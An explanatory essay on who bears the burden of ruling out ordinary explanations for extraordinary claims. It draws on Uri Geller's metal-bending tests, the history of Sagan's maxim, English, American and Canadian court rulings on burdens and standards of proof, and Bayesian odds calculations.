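# Who must rule out ordinary explanations for an extraordinary claim? The burden of proof and the magic-trick analogy

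## What is a burden of proof, and what makes a claim extraordinary?

The burden of proof is the duty to support a position. If the party with this duty fails to meet it, the position is not accepted. Courts have rules for assigning the burden, but scientists, historians and people in everyday arguments do not. They disagree about it most when someone reports a phenomenon that known causes seem unable to produce. The question is then whether the claimant must first rule out fraud, error, chance and faulty memory, or whether doubters must show which of these ordinary explanations is true.

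In 1974 John Hasted, professor of experimental physics at Birkbeck College in London, began to test Uri Geller, an Israeli performer who claimed to bend metal by thought. *Metal-Bending Research*, an article in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, relates what Hasted reported. He handed Geller a spoon that another of his subjects had already bent. Within seconds, as Hasted watched closely, the bend softened until he could hold the spoon by both ends and move it gently to and fro. The article describes the metal as "soft as chewing gum". Suppose nobody in the room could explain how this happened.

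There are reasons for doubt. John Taylor, who also investigated metal bending, concluded in 1980 that he had mostly found "poor experimentation, shoddy theory, and human gullibility". According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Whatever happened to*, Geller visited the Stanford Research Institute in California in 1972, where the researcher Harold Puthoff reported that Geller could not bend metal under laboratory conditions. But neither Taylor's conclusion nor Puthoff's report explains what happened to Hasted's spoon, which is what the two sides dispute.

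### Three questions that people run together

Who must speak first? Hasted, plainly. Until he reports something, a doubter has nothing to doubt.

The evidence needed may be as little as one physicist's word, or it may be a film or a dozen repetitions with spoons that Geller has never touched.

Who must rule out the ordinary explanations? Geller might have weakened the metal beforehand or switched spoons. Hasted might have looked away for a moment or misremembered the order of events. Hasted could try to rule out each possibility himself, or he could wait for a critic to show that one of them occurred.

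The answers to these questions are independent. Someone can agree that Hasted must speak first and that a single eyewitness report is too little, and still hold that a critic who alleges a switch must produce some sign of one. Much bad argument about strange claims comes from confusing the questions. "You made the claim, so you must rule out every trick" assumes, without argument, that whoever must speak first must also rule out the alternatives. "Nobody has found the trick, so the power is real" treats the doubters' failure to find a trick as enough evidence for the power.

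### Terms borrowed from the law

Lawyers have separate names for several of these duties.

The *burden of production* is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for anyone to consider it at all. A tenant who says that last month's rent is paid must show something, such as a receipt or a bank statement, before the landlord has to look into it. In an American court, a witness's direct testimony is usually enough, according to vLex's *§ 4.04 Burden of Production*, a chapter in an online law library. The chapter gives an exception called the "physical facts" rule, under which a judge will not let a jury believe testimony that physical facts contradict. In the stock example, a witness swears that the sun rose at midnight in Chicago, and the judge rejects the testimony without weighing the witness's honesty. Hasted's report is a harder case because we can check a sunrise in an almanac, but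 have no similar record of what one piece of cutlery did in one laboratory.

The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince whoever decides, and the party who has it loses if doubt remains. Suppose the tenant's receipt is illegible and the landlord's ledger is missing a page, so the evidence is evenly balanced. If the tenant has the burden of persuasion, the tenant has to pay again. FindLaw's *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) records a dispute over this burden in claims for coal miners' benefits. The US Department of Labor followed a "true doubt" rule, under which the miner won when the evidence for and against a claim was tied. The governing statute put the "burden of proof" on the party seeking an award. The Department read the phrase as meaning only the burden of production, which would have let the rule stand. The Supreme Court read it as the burden of persuasion and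 struck the rule down, so a miner with tied evidence would lose. Justice Souter dissented and sided with the Department, according to LexPlug's summary, *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*. Since even Supreme Court justices have disagreed about what "burden of proof" means, people arguing about extraordinary claims should probably say which meaning they intend.

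The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be to meet the burden of persuasion. A faint smell of gas is enough reason to open a window, but not to accuse the neighbour of tampering with the pipe. Courts use fixed standards, from "more likely than not" up to "beyond reasonable doubt".

A *presumption* is a position that stands until someone gives enough reason to drop it. For example, most people presume that a correctly addressed letter arrived unless the addressee gives them reason to think otherwise. vLex's *Section 2.6 Thayer or “Bursting Bubble” Approach* (2014) describes the traditional American rule, under which a presumption shifts the burden of production to the other side but not the burden of persuasion. Once the other side produces contrary evidence, the case continues as though the presumption had never existed. Outside court, the word usually means something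 harder to overturn. Someone who presumes that spoons bend only by known causes does not drop the presumption at the first report to the contrary.

How far the legal model applies outside court is disputed. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) acknowledges the doubts but defends a limited use of the model, arguing that trials and ordinary arguments share an underlying structure. An important difference for strange phenomena is that a court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is tied, while scientists can leave a question open for decades. A claimant who fails to persuade scientists has only failed to change what they accept.

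### Improbable, as opposed to new, unwelcome or important

From here on, an extraordinary claim means one with a very low *prior probability*, which is its probability given what was already well established, before anyone considers the new evidence. In the first issue of Zetetic Scholar (1978), a journal about claims of the paranormal, the philosopher Laurent Beauregard distinguished surprising events that are abnormal from those that are paranormal. The birth of conjoined twins is abnormal because it breaks a familiar regularity but no well-established principle. Geller bending your spoon with his mind would be paranormal because it seems to contradict a fundamental law.

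Improbable things happen all the time, so improbability alone does not make an event extraordinary. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace discussed this in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which dates from the 1810s. If someone draws one ticket from an urn of a million numbered tickets, whichever number comes out had one chance in a million, but nobody is astonished. If someone draws the only white ball from an urn that also holds 999,999 black ones, the odds are the same, but the event is extraordinary. Laplace explained the difference by saying that we sort events into classes. The white ball is in a class of its own, set against an enormous class of black balls, whereas no ticket stands out from the others. An event is therefore extraordinary when that *kind* of event is improbable. Outside examples like these, we have to use background knowledge to judge how probable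 each kind of event is.

The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who edited the journal, argued in the same issue that the relevant background knowledge is the general body of scientific knowledge. In *On the Extraordinary*, he judged a claim by how far it departs from what that knowledge would lead one to expect, and considered personal astonishment a poor guide. An adult thirty inches tall would amaze most people but contradict no theory. He thought many scientists ranked strange claims the wrong way round. They find Bigfoot more bizarre than telepathy, even though a new species of ape would change zoology very little and telepathy would require rebuilding psychology. He also treated extraordinariness as a matter of degree.

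Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that this merely replaces one vague word with another, since "unexpected" describes a feeling. This is not quite fair, because although Deming quotes Truzzi's remark that personal surprise varies with experience, Truzzi went straight on to say that scientific expectations are much easier to assess. Deming argues more usefully that a claim is not extraordinary just because it is new or because most experts dislike it. His example is the aeroplane. People had watched countless heavy objects fall, but none had an engine and wings, so the observations did not count against powered flight. For the same reason, he objects to geologists who applied the word "extraordinary" to the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago, a hypothesis supported by physical evidence.

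Deming's own test, though, is too strict. He requires a very large number of earlier failed trials under identical conditions, and holds that the earlier failures no longer count if a single condition changes. By that test, Geller's spoon bending would not be extraordinary either, because nobody had run a large number of failed trials with Geller, that spoon and that room. Background knowledge has to include theories that apply beyond the exact cases observed, or nothing would ever be improbable in advance.

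A claim's importance is also separate from its improbability. A drug that modestly lowers blood pressure could save many lives, but such a drug is not improbable. A company's bankruptcy is bad news for its staff, but companies go bankrupt every week. High stakes can be a good reason to raise the standard of proof, because a mistake would do more harm, but they don't change the prior probability. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who made the maxim about extraordinary claims famous, blurred this distinction. *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Loxton, 2012) quotes a 1994 interview about alien abduction in which Sagan applied the maxim to "issues of this importance".

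### How evidence moves a probability

Bayes' rule gives the relation between a prior probability and new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the claim with a rival before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true.

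Suppose a bag holds 99 fair coins and one with heads on both sides. You take a coin without looking and toss it five times, and it lands heads every time. Is it the two-headed coin?

The prior odds that the coin is two-headed are 1 to 99. A two-headed coin always gives five heads in five tosses, and a fair coin does so one time in 32, so the likelihood ratio is 32. The posterior odds are therefore 32 to 99, a probability of about 24 per cent. Counting gives the same answer. If you repeated the procedure 3,200 times, you would draw the two-headed coin about 32 times and get five heads each time. You would draw a fair coin about 3,168 times, and about 99 of those draws would also give five heads. Most runs of five heads come from fair coins because there are so many more of them. Two more heads would bring the odds to 128 to 99, making it more likely than not that the coin is two-headed.

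Beauregard used an equivalent formula for paranormal claims. He assumed that the evidence is certain to appear if the claim is true, so its strength depends only on L, the probability of getting the same evidence if the claim is false. He imagined a generous sceptic who sets L at one half, which makes the likelihood ratio 2. If the sceptic started with odds of one to a million, the evidence raises those odds to two to a million. A believer who started at even odds and accepts the same L is now at two to one. Both have seen the same spoon and agree on how strong the evidence is, but they reach different odds because they started with different odds.

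L covers every ordinary way the evidence could arise, including sleight of hand, a weakened spoon, a careless observer, and the unknown alternative, an ordinary explanation that nobody has thought of yet. The probability of the evidence if the claim is true cannot exceed 1, so the evidence can be strong only if L is small. To raise odds of one to a million to even odds, L must fall to about one in a million. Somebody therefore has to make it improbable that the evidence would arise in an ordinary way, but the arithmetic doesn't determine who.

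### Where the maxim came from

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is much older than Sagan. The earliest version in the dated list in quotation researcher Garson O'Toole's *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (2021) is from Benjamin Bayly, a Bristol clergyman writing about people who claimed revelations from God: "These matters being very extraordinary, will require a very extraordinary proof". It is dated 1708, when the corrected and enlarged second edition of Bayly's *An essay on inspiration* was published. The first edition appeared anonymously in 1707, so the sentence may be a year older. The book's title page makes a distinction that would have helped Hasted, between the proofs a prophet needs for his own conviction and those he must produce to convince the world.

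Another clergyman, Arthur Ashley Sykes, asked for "extraordinary evidence" in 1740, eight years before David Hume published his argument against believing reports of miracles. Laplace gave a reason for requiring such evidence. He wrote that witnesses may deceive or be mistaken, and that the less probable the event, the more probable deception or error becomes by comparison. Writers usually cite his *Essay* for this idea, but O'Toole (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found nearly the same French sentence in a yearbook printed in 1811, and O'Toole's later list dates it to 1810.

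In the nineteenth century, people used the maxim mostly in religious disputes. Christians used it against Quakers and Spiritualists, for example. Loxton found the familiar wording, with "demand" instead of "require", in a 1911 book that defended spirit photography and claimed to provide the extraordinary evidence.

Some modern attributions need correcting. Truzzi wrote "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" in a letter to *Parapsychology Review* in 1975, contrasting a witness who saw two men shaking hands with one who saw two men floating in the air. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, dates Truzzi's original phrase to 1978, three years too late. Loxton has Sagan using his version before Truzzi, by 1974, in *Broca's Brain*, but that book came out in 1979. Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*,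 found no Sagan wording earlier than one in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. Truzzi later said that he had based the phrase on Hume and Laplace and that Sagan had popularised it. The dates fit that account, but they cannot show that Sagan took the words from him.

All these versions concern the amount or strength of evidence. Writers who also wanted to specify who must supply it, or what it must exclude, had to add that themselves. In 1911 Joseph Rinn, an American investigator of spirit mediums, asked for "wonderful evidence" and complained in the same sentence that no medium had ever produced phenomena where fraud was impossible. In *Broca's Brain*, as Deming notes, Sagan put the burden of proof on those who make the proposals, and he did so in a different sentence from the maxim. The maxim alone would allow someone other than the claimant to supply the evidence. If a hostile magician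 had brought his own spoon, searched Geller, and still watched the metal soften, he would have done as much to meet the maxim as Hasted could.

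## How do criminal and civil courts decide who must exclude other explanations?

Judges must decide who has to supply the evidence and who has to rule out other explanations, because someone's liberty or money depends on the answer. They have also had to explain their rules in writing. The best-known of these rules in English criminal law comes from a shooting case.

In December 1934 Reginald Woolmington, a young farm worker in the west of England, shot and killed his wife, who had left him. He admitted holding the gun, but said he had brought it only to frighten her by threatening to kill himself, and that it had gone off by accident. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to rule out an accident or Woolmington had to prove one.

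The first jury could not agree on a verdict. At a second trial, the judge told the jurors that once the prosecution had shown that Woolmington caused the death, he had to prove that it was an accident. They convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. In *Woolmington v. DPP* (1935), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the conviction. Viscount Sankey held that the prosecution had to prove the intention as well as the killing, so Woolmington did not have to convince the jurors that the shot was an accident. They had to acquit him if all the evidence, including his own story, left them with a reasonable doubt.

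*Golden Thread of British Justice*, an online summary of the case, quotes one of Sankey's reasons. If a judge could rule partway through a trial that the prosecution had made its case and that the prisoner must now prove his innocence, the judge would be deciding the case in the jury's place, because he would be telling the jury to convict whenever the prisoner failed. This reason depends on how English courts divide work between judge and jury, so it has little force outside them.

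Sankey allowed exceptions for insanity and for crimes where a statute puts the burden on the accused. English judges also do not expect prosecutors to anticipate every possible defence. A man who says he hit someone in self-defence has the burden of production, so he must first point to some evidence for that claim, which may be only his own testimony. The prosecution then has the burden of persuasion and must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt.

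### How sure must the court be?

In the 1960s a New York judge found that a twelve-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law let the family court decide such cases on a "preponderance of the evidence". This is the American name for the *balance of probabilities*, which requires only that the alleged event be more likely than not. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove the theft beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but answered that the statute required only a preponderance. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The US Supreme Court reversed the finding in *In re Winship* (1970), where the majority held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up the crime, for a child as well as an adult.

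Justice Harlan agreed and explained why courts use different standards. Courts cannot know for certain what happened in the past, so they will sometimes find against someone who did nothing or clear someone who did it. A higher standard of proof makes wrongful convictions rarer and wrongful acquittals more common, so the choice of standard should depend on how bad each mistake is. Harlan thought the two mistakes equally serious in a private dispute over money, but in a criminal trial he thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

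Harlan gave this argument in words and cited an article on decision theory for a fuller analysis. To put it mathematically, let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the accused did it. Let L1 be the loss from wrongly finding against the accused, and L2 the loss from a wrongful acquittal. Assume that correct verdicts cause no loss.

A finding against the accused is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × L1. An acquittal is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × L2. The court should therefore find against the accused when

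(1 − *p*) × L1 < *p* × L2

which rearranges to

*p* > L1 / (L1 + L2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the balance of probabilities. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Suppose a defendant is 80 per cent likely to be guilty on the evidence. Counting a wrongful conviction as 10 units of harm and a wrongful acquittal as 1, convicting has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and acquitting has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The court should therefore acquit, even though the defendant is probably guilty.

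The ten-to-one ratio resembles that of the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But Blackstone was counting people, whereas the formula compares how bad the two kinds of mistake are, so a court that follows it may not free ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. If 1,000 defendants were each guilty with a probability of 0.95, a court with a threshold of 0.91 would convict them all. About 50 of them would be innocent, and no guilty person would escape. The number of mistakes of each kind depends on which cases reach court as well as on the threshold.

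Judges rarely put a figure on reasonable doubt. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who wrote that "no one has yet invented or discovered a mode of measurement" for the strength of a belief. Yet the family court judge had told the two standards apart without any figures. He believed that the boy took the money, and he accepted that the proof might still leave a reasonable doubt. Harlan also warned against treating a preponderance as a matter of the quantity of evidence. The judge or jury must decide what they believe probably happened, and ten witnesses who repeat the same rumour may count for less than one person who was in the room.

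American courts also have an intermediate standard, usually called "clear and convincing" evidence. A note in the *Winship* judgment cites a 1966 case in which the justices required "clear, unequivocal, and convincing evidence" before the government could deport someone. Although deportation is not a criminal conviction, they thought it too drastic to order on the evidence that would settle a negligence claim. If a wrongful deportation were three times as bad as a wrongful refusal to deport, the formula would give a threshold of 0.75, though the justices gave no number.

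English courts have declined to add a third standard of proof. A ruling reported in the Law Gazette recognised only the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Applied strictly, the formula would give a different threshold for every case, since no two mistakes do exactly the same harm. Courts give up that precision so that juries can remember the standards.

### Reasoning from clues

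A standard of proof defines how sure jurors must be, but it does not help them reason from clues. Lawyers call clues *circumstantial evidence* because the jury has to infer the fact in dispute from them. For example, a dripping raincoat on someone entering a courthouse is circumstantial evidence of rain.

Hodge's Case, an English trial in 1838, produced a famous rule about circumstantial evidence. Someone had robbed and killed a woman in a lane on her way home from market. Witnesses had seen Hodge near the lane shortly before, but also four other people. Later that day, some miles away, another witness saw him bury something that turned out to be money, roughly the sum the woman was thought to have carried. The judge, Baron Alderson, told the jurors that to convict Hodge, they had to find these facts both consistent with his guilt and "inconsistent with any other rational conclusion". The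 jury acquitted him.

The York University legal commentary *R v Villaroman* (2016) quotes Alderson's warning that when people fit facts together, they tend to look for ones that support a conclusion and "often slightly to distort" them. He added that a single circumstance inconsistent with guilt matters more than all the others, because it destroys the hypothesis of guilt.

His point can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. If the buried money was consistent with guilt, then this evidence would be fairly probable if Hodge were the killer. That probability is only the numerator of the ratio. The jurors also had to consider the denominator, which is how probable the evidence would be if Hodge were innocent, and people in 1838 might have had other reasons to bury money.

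### What the accuser has to check

More than a century later, in a case about proving tax evasion, American judges abandoned Alderson's formula but kept much of the duty behind it. Investigators estimated how much a taxpayer's wealth had grown over a year and added what the taxpayer had spent. If the total was much larger than the reported income, they treated the difference as hidden income. The method depends on excluding other explanations, because the money might have come from savings, a gift, a loan or an inheritance.

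Marion Holland and his wife ran a hotel. In 1948 their wealth grew by about $32,000, but they reported only about $10,000 of taxable income. They said they had been spending old savings from the $104,000 in cash they had put aside before 1933. By their account, most of it was in $100 bills, and over the years they had stored it in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box.

In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the US Supreme Court upheld the defendants' convictions even though the trial judge had refused to tell the jurors that circumstantial evidence must exclude every reasonable hypothesis except guilt. The Court held that this extra instruction is "confusing and incorrect" if the judge has properly explained reasonable doubt. Circumstantial evidence and eyewitness testimony can both point to the wrong person, so in either case the jurors have to weigh the chance that the evidence correctly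 points to guilt against the chance that it misleads.

In the same judgment, however, the justices wrote that a case built solely on such calculations is only as strong as the government's refutation of the taxpayer's reasonable explanations. If the taxpayer gives investigators leads that they could reasonably check, and that would establish innocence if true, the investigators should check them. If they do not, the trial judge may assume that the leads are true and find the case too weak to go to a jury.

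Nobody could show directly that the canvas bag had never held a fortune, but investigators showed that the Hollands had lived like people without one. In the 1920s and 1930s the couple had lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20, run up $35,000 in debts that they never paid, and lived apart for about eight years to save money. Holland's tax returns, which went back to 1913, showed too little income for him to have saved a fortune. The couple had also paid for hotel improvements in instalments and with small bills.

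The Hollands objected that the government had not ruled out every gift, loan and inheritance. The justices replied that it didn't have to, because it had shown a likely source of the money. Business at the hotel had apparently grown, but the reported profits had fallen to about a quarter of what the previous management had declared, and the Hollands had destroyed the cash-register tapes. An accuser who has good evidence for one explanation therefore doesn't always have to rule out each of the others.

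The justices were also careful about drawing inferences from a taxpayer's silence. An honest person may be unable to reconstruct years of finances, and they thought that requiring taxpayers to account for every increase in their wealth would tend to shift the burden of proof. Still, they warned that once the government has established its case, a defendant who offers no answer takes a risk.

### What does "reasonable" leave out?

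Courts say that prosecutors need to exclude only *reasonable* alternatives to guilt. If they had to exclude every *possible* one, they could never convict anyone, because the accused might have an unknown twin or a stranger might have planted all the evidence. In *R. v. Villaroman* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada carefully tried to explain what makes an alternative reasonable.

Oswald Villaroman took his laptop to a repair shop, where a technician found illegal sexual images of children on it. He admitted that the laptop was his, so the main question was whether he had knowingly possessed the files. The trial judge convicted him, but the Alberta Court of Appeal acquitted him, partly because other people might have used the laptop.

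Justice Cromwell, writing for the Supreme Court of Canada, used a wet road to illustrate the danger of reasoning from clues. You look out of the window, see that the road is wet and conclude that it has rained. Then you notice that the pavements are dry, or hear what might be a street-cleaning machine. Seeing a wet road was not enough to rule out the machine, but you had assumed rain. Cromwell thought it generally helpful to warn jurors against such assumptions when a case depends mostly on circumstantial evidence, though judges may use their own words.

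Cromwell also rejected an older view that an innocent explanation must rest on proven facts, because that would force the accused to prove something. A gap in the prosecution's evidence can support such an explanation, as when nobody has checked whether the pavements are wet. But prosecutors need not disprove "every possible conjecture, no matter how irrational or fanciful". An alternative must be based on logic and experience, applied to the evidence or to the lack of it. He admitted that the line between a plausible theory and speculation is not always easy to draw.

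In Villaroman's case, the Court of Appeal had wondered whether he took his laptop to work, or kept it during the day at a college among friends and fellow students. Cromwell called these scenarios "purely speculative". But people do take laptops to work, and the prosecution had no evidence of where Villaroman kept his, so these possibilities were neither irrational nor fanciful.

The decision is easier to defend if one considers what an innocent explanation would require. The laptop's only user account was in Villaroman's name. Somebody had installed the file-sharing program the day the account was created and had used the laptop almost daily since. Some of the files had explicit names and had been there for about three months. The two people he was known to live with had not put them there. A visitor or colleague could have downloaded the files, but Villaroman would also have had to remain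 unaware of them. An ordinary explanation can therefore become unreasonable because of the extra assumptions it needs to fit the evidence.

Cromwell called the case less than overwhelming and accepted that another judge might have decided it differently. In his view, the appeal judges were wrong to retry the case instead of asking whether the trial judge's conclusion was reasonable. The Supreme Court set aside the acquittal and sent the case back for a decision on a separate dispute about the police search.

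His judgment also bears on explanations that nobody has thought of yet. Cromwell distinguished an innocent inference, which is a theory of what happened, from a reasonable doubt, which is a state of mind. The doubt does not need to be a finding of fact supported by evidence. Jurors may think the case is too weak without having another account of what happened, and the defence does not have to name the real culprit. But the law does not demand absolute certainty. If the mere possibility of an unimagined explanation were enough for reasonable doubt, jurors would have to acquit in every trial.

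### When the alleged event is itself improbable

In a civil case, the party who asserts a fact generally has to prove it on the balance of probabilities. It is less obvious how a judge should apply this standard when the alleged event is rare.

In 1993 a fifteen-year-old girl told English police that her mother's partner had been sexually abusing her since she was seven or eight. A criminal jury acquitted him. The local authority then asked a civil court for care orders over her three younger sisters, relying entirely on her allegations. The judge was more than a little suspicious that the girl's account was true, but he refused the orders because he was not sure "to the requisite high standard of proof". The House of Lords dismissed the local authority's appeal by three to two in *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1995).

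Lord Nicholls, in the majority, said that the standard was the ordinary balance of probabilities, however grave the allegation, but that judges should consider how likely the alleged event was to begin with. He wrote that fraud is usually less likely than negligence, and deliberate injury less likely than accidental injury. "The more improbable the event, the stronger must be the evidence" that it occurred. This is close to the maxim about extraordinary claims, but Nicholls insisted that it does not raise the standard of proof.

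Bayes' rule shows why he could say both things. An event's improbability lowers its prior odds, while the posterior odds a court requires depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The error-cost formula requires posterior odds above L1 to L2, so in a civil case where both mistakes are equally bad, the odds must simply be better than even. If fraud starts at odds of 1 to 9 and negligence at 1 to 2, the likelihood ratio must be above 9 to establish the fraud but only above 2 to establish the negligence. A criminal court that thought a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would require posterior odds above 10 to 1, and therefore a likelihood ratio above 90 for the same fraud.

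Nicholls considered letting the standard of proof rise with the seriousness of the allegation. He saw the attraction, but doubted that this would add much in practice and thought it would cause confusion.

Nicholls's own wording also caused some confusion, because he wrote that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true. According to Baroness Hale, one of the judges who returned to the subject in 2008, many lawyers thought he required a higher standard of proof for serious allegations. Community Care's *Cafcass*, a news report on the later ruling, traces the misunderstanding to a passage about being "more sure" before finding serious allegations proved. In the House of Lords judgment, those words describe an "instinctive feeling" that Nicholls thought the ordinary standard could accommodate.

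The later case, *In re B (Children)*, also concerned alleged abuse of a stepdaughter, and the trial judge could not decide whether it had happened. Hale announced that the standard was the balance of probabilities, "neither more nor less", as Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported. The standard does not change with the seriousness of the allegation or of its consequences. She also denied any "logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". Heavy drinking, for example, can seriously harm children, and it is common. Murder is rare, but it is not at all improbable when a body is found with its throat cut and no weapon nearby.

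Hale illustrated this with an animal in Regent's Park, the London park that contains the zoo. Lord Hoffmann had said in an earlier case that it would take stronger evidence to show that the animal was a lion than an Alsatian. Hale agreed that an animal on grass where people walk their dogs is more likely to be a dog. But if the animal is beside the lions' enclosure and the door is open, it may well be more likely to be a lion.

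The example corrects a common mistake about prior probabilities. Lions are rare in London, but a judge who knows about the open door should not start from how rare they are in general. Hoffmann made a similar point in the 2008 case. If it is clear that one of two people injured a child, it makes no sense to start by saying that most people don't injure children, because the question is which of the two did.

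### Claims that make no sense, and theories that merely survive

American judges have gone further and stopped some implausible claims before trial. Zenith and another American television maker accused a group of Japanese competitors of conspiring for some twenty years to drive American companies out of business by selling televisions in the United States at a loss, and then to raise prices.

In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the plaintiffs' evidence had to tend to exclude the possibility that the Japanese companies accused of conspiring had acted independently. Competing companies also cut their prices, so low prices alone could not show a conspiracy. The majority added that plaintiffs need more persuasive evidence than usual if their claim makes no economic sense. The alleged conspirators would have had to accept two decades of losses in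 the hope of a monopoly they still had not gained. Zenith and RCA, both American, still had the largest market shares.

The majority also considered the particular harm a false finding would do. A court that wrongly inferred a conspiracy from low prices would punish companies for competing and discourage others from cutting their prices. The justices therefore had a reason to ask for more evidence apart from the improbability of the scheme.

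The decision concerned the burden of production, since the question was whether the plaintiffs had enough evidence to go to trial. "Tend to exclude" is also a weaker requirement than Alderson's, because evidence can count against independent action without ruling it out. Even so, the four dissenting justices objected that judges would now weigh the evidence themselves, which is a jury's job. In 1992 the Supreme Court said that *Matsushita* had not created a special burden, and that a plaintiff's inferences need only be reasonable. This seems the safer reading, because a judge who could dismiss a claim merely for being surprising would prevent the plaintiff from showing a jury why it might be true.

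A British shipping case shows the opposite temptation, to accept a strange theory because its rivals have failed. In 1976 the cargo ship *Popi M* sank in calm weather off Algeria after water poured in through a hole in its side. To claim on their insurance, the owners had to prove that a peril of the sea had caused the loss. They suggested that a submerged submarine had hit the ship, while the insurers suggested that its old plating had worn out. The trial judge thought a submarine extremely improbable, but he found it even harder to see how wear and tear could have made the hole, so he accepted the submarine theory.

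In *The Popi M* (1985), the Law Lords reversed his decision. Lord Brandon quoted Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth. Brandon thought this a poor guide for judges. The trial judge did not have to choose between the two theories, because he could have found that the owners had failed to prove their case. Holmes's rule works only if one knows enough to eliminate every other explanation, and the ship lay in deep water where nobody had examined it. Brandon also thought it defied common sense to find that an extremely improbable event had probably happened merely because the judge found the other theory even less likely.

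To see the mistake, suppose the probability of a submarine was 4 per cent, the probability of ordinary wear was 1 per cent, and the remaining 95 per cent covered unidentified causes. The submarine would be four times as likely as wear, but it would still almost certainly not be the cause. Hoffmann's example of the injured child is different because the evidence had already narrowed the list to two people. How often evidence can rule out all but a few possibilities is a separate and difficult question.

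### How a new phenomenon differs from a court case

A court has to decide by a certain date. The *Popi M* judges did not have to name the cause of the sinking, but they had to settle the claim, and the insurers kept their money. *In re H* shows how harsh this can be. Nicholls accepted that a court could protect a child from a future risk that was less than fifty-fifty, since the child might need protection just as much. But he held that the judge must base any finding of such a risk on proven facts. The older girl's allegations were unproved, so the judge could not rely on his suspicion that they were true.

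The local authority's lawyer complained that this would give children the least protection from the worst abuse, because grave allegations are the hardest to prove. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, would have let the judge assess the risk on all the evidence. His view has some merit, because a person who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of past abuse would not usually plan as if it were zero. However, parents have an interest in not losing their children on suspicion. A scientist who reads a strange report can give it a probability of 2 per cent, run another test next year, and revise the figure.

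A court also knows who is accusing whom, and of what. The tax investigators in *Holland* could ask the taxpayers for leads because the taxpayers knew their own finances. Hasted's laboratory had no such arrangement, and the person best placed to know whether anyone had tampered with the spoon was Geller, whose reputation depended on there having been no tampering. By contrast with a court case, anyone may join an argument about a strange phenomenon, and the question can change from whether a spoon softened to whether some people can bend metal by thought.

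Courts exclude some evidence even when it is relevant. In *Winship*, the US Supreme Court quoted an earlier opinion that guilt must be proved only with evidence the established rules permit, because those rules protect people from unjust convictions. A judge may, for example, keep a defendant's past frauds from the jury so that jurors don't convict on reputation alone. An experimenter testing a performer, by contrast, would be foolish to ignore an earlier record of cheating.

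Finally, courts usually deal with kinds of events that everyone knows can happen. People commit murder, hide income and fix prices, and submarines sometimes hit ships. Nicholls could say that fraud is less likely than negligence because courts had seen plenty of both. Hale's example of a lion involved a zoo, where people expect to find lions. Nobody has a comparable record of metal bent by thought from which to judge how often it happens or when to expect it.

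## How much evidence does an improbable claim need?

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a test for reports of events that have no such record. He was writing about miracles, which he defined as violations of the laws of nature. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the person would "either deceive or be deceived". He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

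Bayes' rule turns this into a comparison of numbers. Call the miracle M and the report R. After hearing the report, the odds on the miracle are

P(M | R) / P(not M | R) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(R | M) / P(R | not M)]

where P(R | M) is the probability that someone would make this report if the miracle had happened. Since the miracle is very improbable, P(not M) is almost 1, and P(R | M) cannot be more than 1. The odds can therefore be better than even only if, near enough,

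P(R | not M) < P(M)

The chance of getting the report if no miracle happened must be smaller than the prior chance of the miracle. The English mathematician Charles Babbage later used Hume's principles to put the probability of a man's returning to life at one in 200 billion. If a witness had a one-in-a-million chance of telling such a story falsely, the testimony would raise that probability only to about one in 200,000.

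Hume added that even when the testimony is strong enough, we must still subtract the weaker evidence from the stronger. The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), objects that this counts the same evidence twice. If the odds are 3 to 1 after we have weighed everything, the probability is 75 per cent and there is nothing left to subtract. Earman thinks the rest of the maxim is a tautology, since it tells us only to believe a miracle when the evidence makes it more probable than not. George Campbell, who answered Hume in 1762, had already called the maxim "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant". This criticism is logically fair, but spelling out which probabilities matter is still useful because people often compare the wrong ones.

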